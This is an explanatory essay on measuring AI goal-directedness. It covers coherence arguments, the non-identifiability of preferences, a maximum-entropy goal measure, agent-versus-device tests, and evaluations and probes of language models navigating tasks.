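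Any language model may have learned from its training text that people look things up, so experimenters would have to give the same choice to the original model and to a copy trained on correct answers. The model would also have to understand the options, which rules out models that can barely follow a chat prompt. If the model reliably chose the setting, experimenters could add a drawback, such as making the setting work only when the model gave an answer it had been shown was wrong. A model that still chose the setting would be giving up correct answers for certainty, which a habit of writing confident text would not easily explain.

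## Inferring a goal from how well it predicts behaviour

Experimenters can offer a model a choice between a reference work and a setting that removes its uncertainty, but this helps only if they already have particular goals in mind. An observer who starts with a record of behaviour has to find candidate goals first, and there are far too many to check each one. Some researchers use log loss to find them, by measuring how much better an observer can predict the system when assuming that it has a certain goal. They don't claim that the system itself wants low loss.

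### Any behaviour maximises something

According to coherence arguments, a sensible agent must maximise expected utility, because others could exploit any agent that did not. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. If she has an apple, she will pay a penny to swap it for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple, which leaves her where she started but three pence poorer. These arguments might seem to show that any advanced AI will pursue goals.

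The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, whose argument AI Impacts summarises, points out that coherence does not rule out any behaviour. Whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact history above every other. Even the fruit trader is coherent if she values that sequence of trades. A robot that lies twitching on the ground is coherent too, because it maximises a utility function that favours those twitches. Nobody would call the robot goal-directed, so coherence does not imply goal-directedness.

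Katja Grace, the AI Impacts page's main author, accepts this but thinks that pressure towards coherence may still make agents more goal-directed. An agent might sometimes treat a red ball as worth ten blue ones and sometimes fifteen. If it tries to become consistent, it is more likely to settle on a figure like twelve than to start wanting one particular sequence of red and blue balls. It will then waste less, as a company gets more done if it stops replacing its chief executive with someone who has different plans.

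The pressure might be weak, because the agent has to notice the inconsistency, lose enough by it to care, and be able to change its own preferences. The argument also assumes that the agent has preferences, so it cannot establish that a given system has any.

Grace's reply relies on the idea that wanting red balls is a more natural goal than wanting an exact sequence of balls. This suggests that an observer should choose the simplest goal that explains the behaviour.

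### Simplicity does not identify the goal

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that favouring simple explanations of behaviour is not enough to identify an irrational agent's preferences. They divide an explanation into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a "planner", which turns a reward function into actions. The planner includes the agent's biases and mistakes, so an observer has to infer both parts at once.

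Suppose a woman buys a lottery ticket every week. Each of the following pairs predicts everything she does.

| What she wants | How her planner chooses actions |
|---|---|
| more money | sensibly, but it overrates small chances |
| nothing | it produces her actual behaviour, whatever she wants |
| to do exactly what she does | it takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| to avoid exactly what she does | it takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
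| less money | it acts as the planner in the top row would if she wanted the opposite |

Every reward function fits an agent's behaviour, because an observer can always pair it with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

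This is a serious problem for a machine that tries to serve her by inferring what she wants. A policy's regret is how far its result falls short of the best possible one. Whatever policy the machine follows, her behaviour alone cannot rule out a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible for any policy and any reward function.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any such program can also produce the woman's behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function, and a few more lines of code can turn that behaviour into any of the three middle rows of the table. Those rows are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair.

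The bottom row differs from the top one by only two minus signs. If these add 5 bits to the program, and each extra bit halves a theory's initial probability, the top row starts out 32 times as probable as the bottom one. Observations can't change this ratio, because the two rows always predict the same behaviour. The ratio depends on the programming language, since a language with a built-in command for avoiding things might make the bottom row shorter.

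Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable explanation, in the top row, is much more complex than the three in the middle. A full account would have to specify the exact strength of each of the woman's biases, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. This part of their case is weaker, because the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe are also complicated, yet together they might be the shortest program that generates everything that happens. Similarly, if the woman's brain contains something like a desire for money and a tendency to overrate small chances, the top row might be as short as any, though that would not rule out the bottom row.

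People infer one another's desires all the time, and they often agree about what those desires are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Any measure of goal-directedness needs assumptions of this kind.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, takes four steps:

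1. Choose a candidate utility function.
2. For each level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, find the policy with the most entropy that achieves it.
3. Among these policies, choose the one that predicts the observed behaviour with the lowest log loss.
4. Subtract its loss from the loss of a forecaster who considers every action equally likely.

Maximising entropy in the second step assumes as little as possible about the agent beyond how well it does. For a single choice among n actions, each of these policies has the same form as a preference distribution built from utilities. The probability m(a) of action a is proportional to exp(β u(a)), where β measures how strongly the agent favours better actions. The score is the average of log m(a) + log n over the agent's actual choices, maximised over all β.

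In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can see whether some cheese is on its left or its right, and then moves left or right. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it −1.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| always | 1 bit |
| 90% of the time | 0.531 bits |
| 80% of the time | 0.278 bits |
| 50% of the time, at random | 0 |
| 10% of the time | 0.531 bits |
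| never | 1 bit |

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, the best policy in the family also gives that move a probability of 90%. Its average loss is 0.469 bits, the same as for the biased coin. Random guessing has an average loss of 1 bit, which is 0.531 bits more.

Behaviour can be predictable without scoring highly for a goal. A mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable, but it scores zero for wanting cheese if the cheese is on the left and right equally often.

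Consistently avoiding a goal scores as high on this measure as consistently pursuing it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They defend the measure because it captures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, but they suggest that one could make the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance. The unsigned score has the same problem as the lottery player's two minus signs. The signed version avoids it by assuming that agents generally get more of what they want than they would by chance.

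With more than two actions, avoidance can score lower than pursuit. Suppose there is cheese behind one of four doors. A mouse that always chooses the door with the cheese scores 2 bits. A mouse that always chooses the same empty door scores 0.415 bits, because the hypothesis that it avoids the cheese leaves three doors equally likely.

Multiplying all the utilities by ten does not affect the score, because dividing β by ten cancels the change. The matching agent, by contrast, behaved differently when its utilities changed units. However, scores from different problems are hard to compare, because an agent choosing among n actions can score up to log n per decision.

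When the observer doesn't know the utility function, MacDermott and colleagues search a whole class of them and report the highest score. The class has to be limited, because if a utility function can refer to the agent's own actions, every agent that acts without randomness gets the highest possible score for wanting to do what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. They recommend choosing outcomes to measure, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. But if the observer leaves out the outcome the agent cares about, the agent's score may be misleadingly low.

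The measure was tested in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach an adjacent corner without stepping onto the cliff between them, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The table gives the scores in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Policy | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| optimal, goal of one square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
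| optimal, goal of two squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| optimal, goal of three squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| optimal, goal of four squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50% random moves | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| 90% random moves | 0.008 | 0.091 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The optimal agents headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that valued only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the actual reward did. The search does not always find the best utility function, which explains why 34.3 is lower than 37.8.

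The policy with 10% random moves followed the actual reward the rest of the time, but a different utility function predicted it far better. This is probably because maximum-entropy policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while this agent moved at random as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. An observer who chose the utility function that predicted best would have inferred a different goal from the one the designers used.

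### What a high score supports

A high score shows that assuming the goal improves predictions in the situations the observer tested, but it may not do so elsewhere. The agent trained in mazes with red exits, for example, would score highly both for seeking exits and for seeking red objects. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the world.

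An observer also cannot tell from the score whether the agent wants the goal for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, its highest score for the intermediate outcome is at least as great as its highest score for the final one. Suppose a woman saves money to buy a house, and her choices affect whether she gets one only through her bank balance. Her behaviour is at least as good evidence that she wants a large balance as that she wants a house. An observer could learn more by seeing whether she keeps saving after she inherits a house.

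MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a system's internal workings might identify goals that better predict its behaviour in new situations. Their own measure compares a goal's predictions only with random choice, but a simple mechanical rule might predict the behaviour as well as the goal does.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goals with input-response rules as descriptions of a system. An observer can describe the system as an "agent", by what it optimises, or as a "device", by how it responds to each input. The observer starts by treating both descriptions as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities as the system moves.

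In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. An agent takes a shortest route to one of the balloons, apart from occasional mistakes. A device's move depends on its previous move and what is directly in front of it. The table gives the log loss of each description, converted to bits.

| What the triangle does | Loss as a device | Loss as an agent | Verdict |
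|---|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | device |
| goes straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | agent |
| takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 120.5 | 103.9 | agent |
| heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 93.0 | 43.7 | agent |
| moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | device (92%) |

For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the difference of 9.9 bits makes "agent" more than 900 times as likely as "device". The inefficient route is also evidence for an agent, because a simple reactive rule is unlikely to reach such a remote balloon.

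The test classifies the triangle that changes course as an agent only if agents are allowed to switch goals. If an agent has to keep the same goal throughout, its loss rises to 132.9 bits and the device description has the lower loss. On the random path, guessing among the four directions would lose 200 bits, which is less than either description loses. The test still favours a device because it compares only those two descriptions.

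Orseau and colleagues also discuss a triangle that follows walls. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts its behaviour well enough for the test to classify it as a device, though the triangle might seem to want to avoid walls.

A system can count as an agent under this comparison without planning. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go, contained a network that could play well without searching through future moves. Describing the network mechanically would take a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. By this standard the network is an agent, even though it only reacts to the position on the board. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally easy to describe.

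### Language models that could have done better

Low scores are also ambiguous, because a system might pursue a goal badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

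For example, if a model would build a 15 cm tower by choosing randomly, is able to build a 17 cm tower, and actually builds a 16.5 cm tower, its score is 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately to find out what was achievable. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, with a typical error of 10% per measurement. The researchers recorded how accurately the model estimated a block's height when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would have built with equally accurate estimates.

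All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got readings of 10.17 and 10.29 cm for two of them. With a typical error of about 1 cm, these readings could not show which block was taller. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without taking them.

None of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be fully goal-directed on this task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that their results are uncertain. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still performed below the level its abilities allowed. All of these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current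 systems.

A low score could mean that the model has a different goal rather than a weak one. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which would discourage repeated measurements. Their test measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in its prompt.

### Looking for the goal inside a model

Mistakes can also come from false beliefs. A driver with an outdated map may take a wrong turn while trying hard to get home. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to extract an internal map from GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, while it navigated grids presented as text. The model could see the whole grid and chose one move at a time.

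The model's share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on grids 7 squares wide to 78.7% on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence that the model was responding to the task rather than to a particular layout.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. The goal in the prompt predicts most of what the model did, but not these detours.

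Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small networks that predict some fact from the model's internal activity. Before the model began to reason about a move, a probe could identify the contents of about 70% of the squares. The probe placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but often missed walls.

The researchers then checked the model's moves against this reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map, so false beliefs might explain many of the errors. But some of these matches would happen by chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good when the goal lies diagonally across an open grid. The reconstructed map also predicted the model's moves slightly less accurately overall than the real grid did (82.5% against about 87%).

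The probes also found traces of plans. Before the model reasoned, a probe correctly predicted its next move 41.5% of the time and its next five moves in order 7.3% of the time. Guessing would achieve 25% and 0.1%. After the model reasoned, accuracy on the next move rose to 66.5%, while the accuracy of the reconstructed map fell from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the general layout to the immediate choice.

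A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the map guided the moves, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the positions the probes read, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. Replacing every layer's activity where the model reads the grid is almost the same as showing it a different grid, so this doesn't show that the reconstructed map controls the moves.

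A more selective edit might change only the stored location of the goal. If the model then walked to the new location, around walls it had not encountered before, the stored location would help direct its behaviour. Researchers would still have to find out whether reaching that square was a goal in itself or whether the model went there only because the prompt had told it to.
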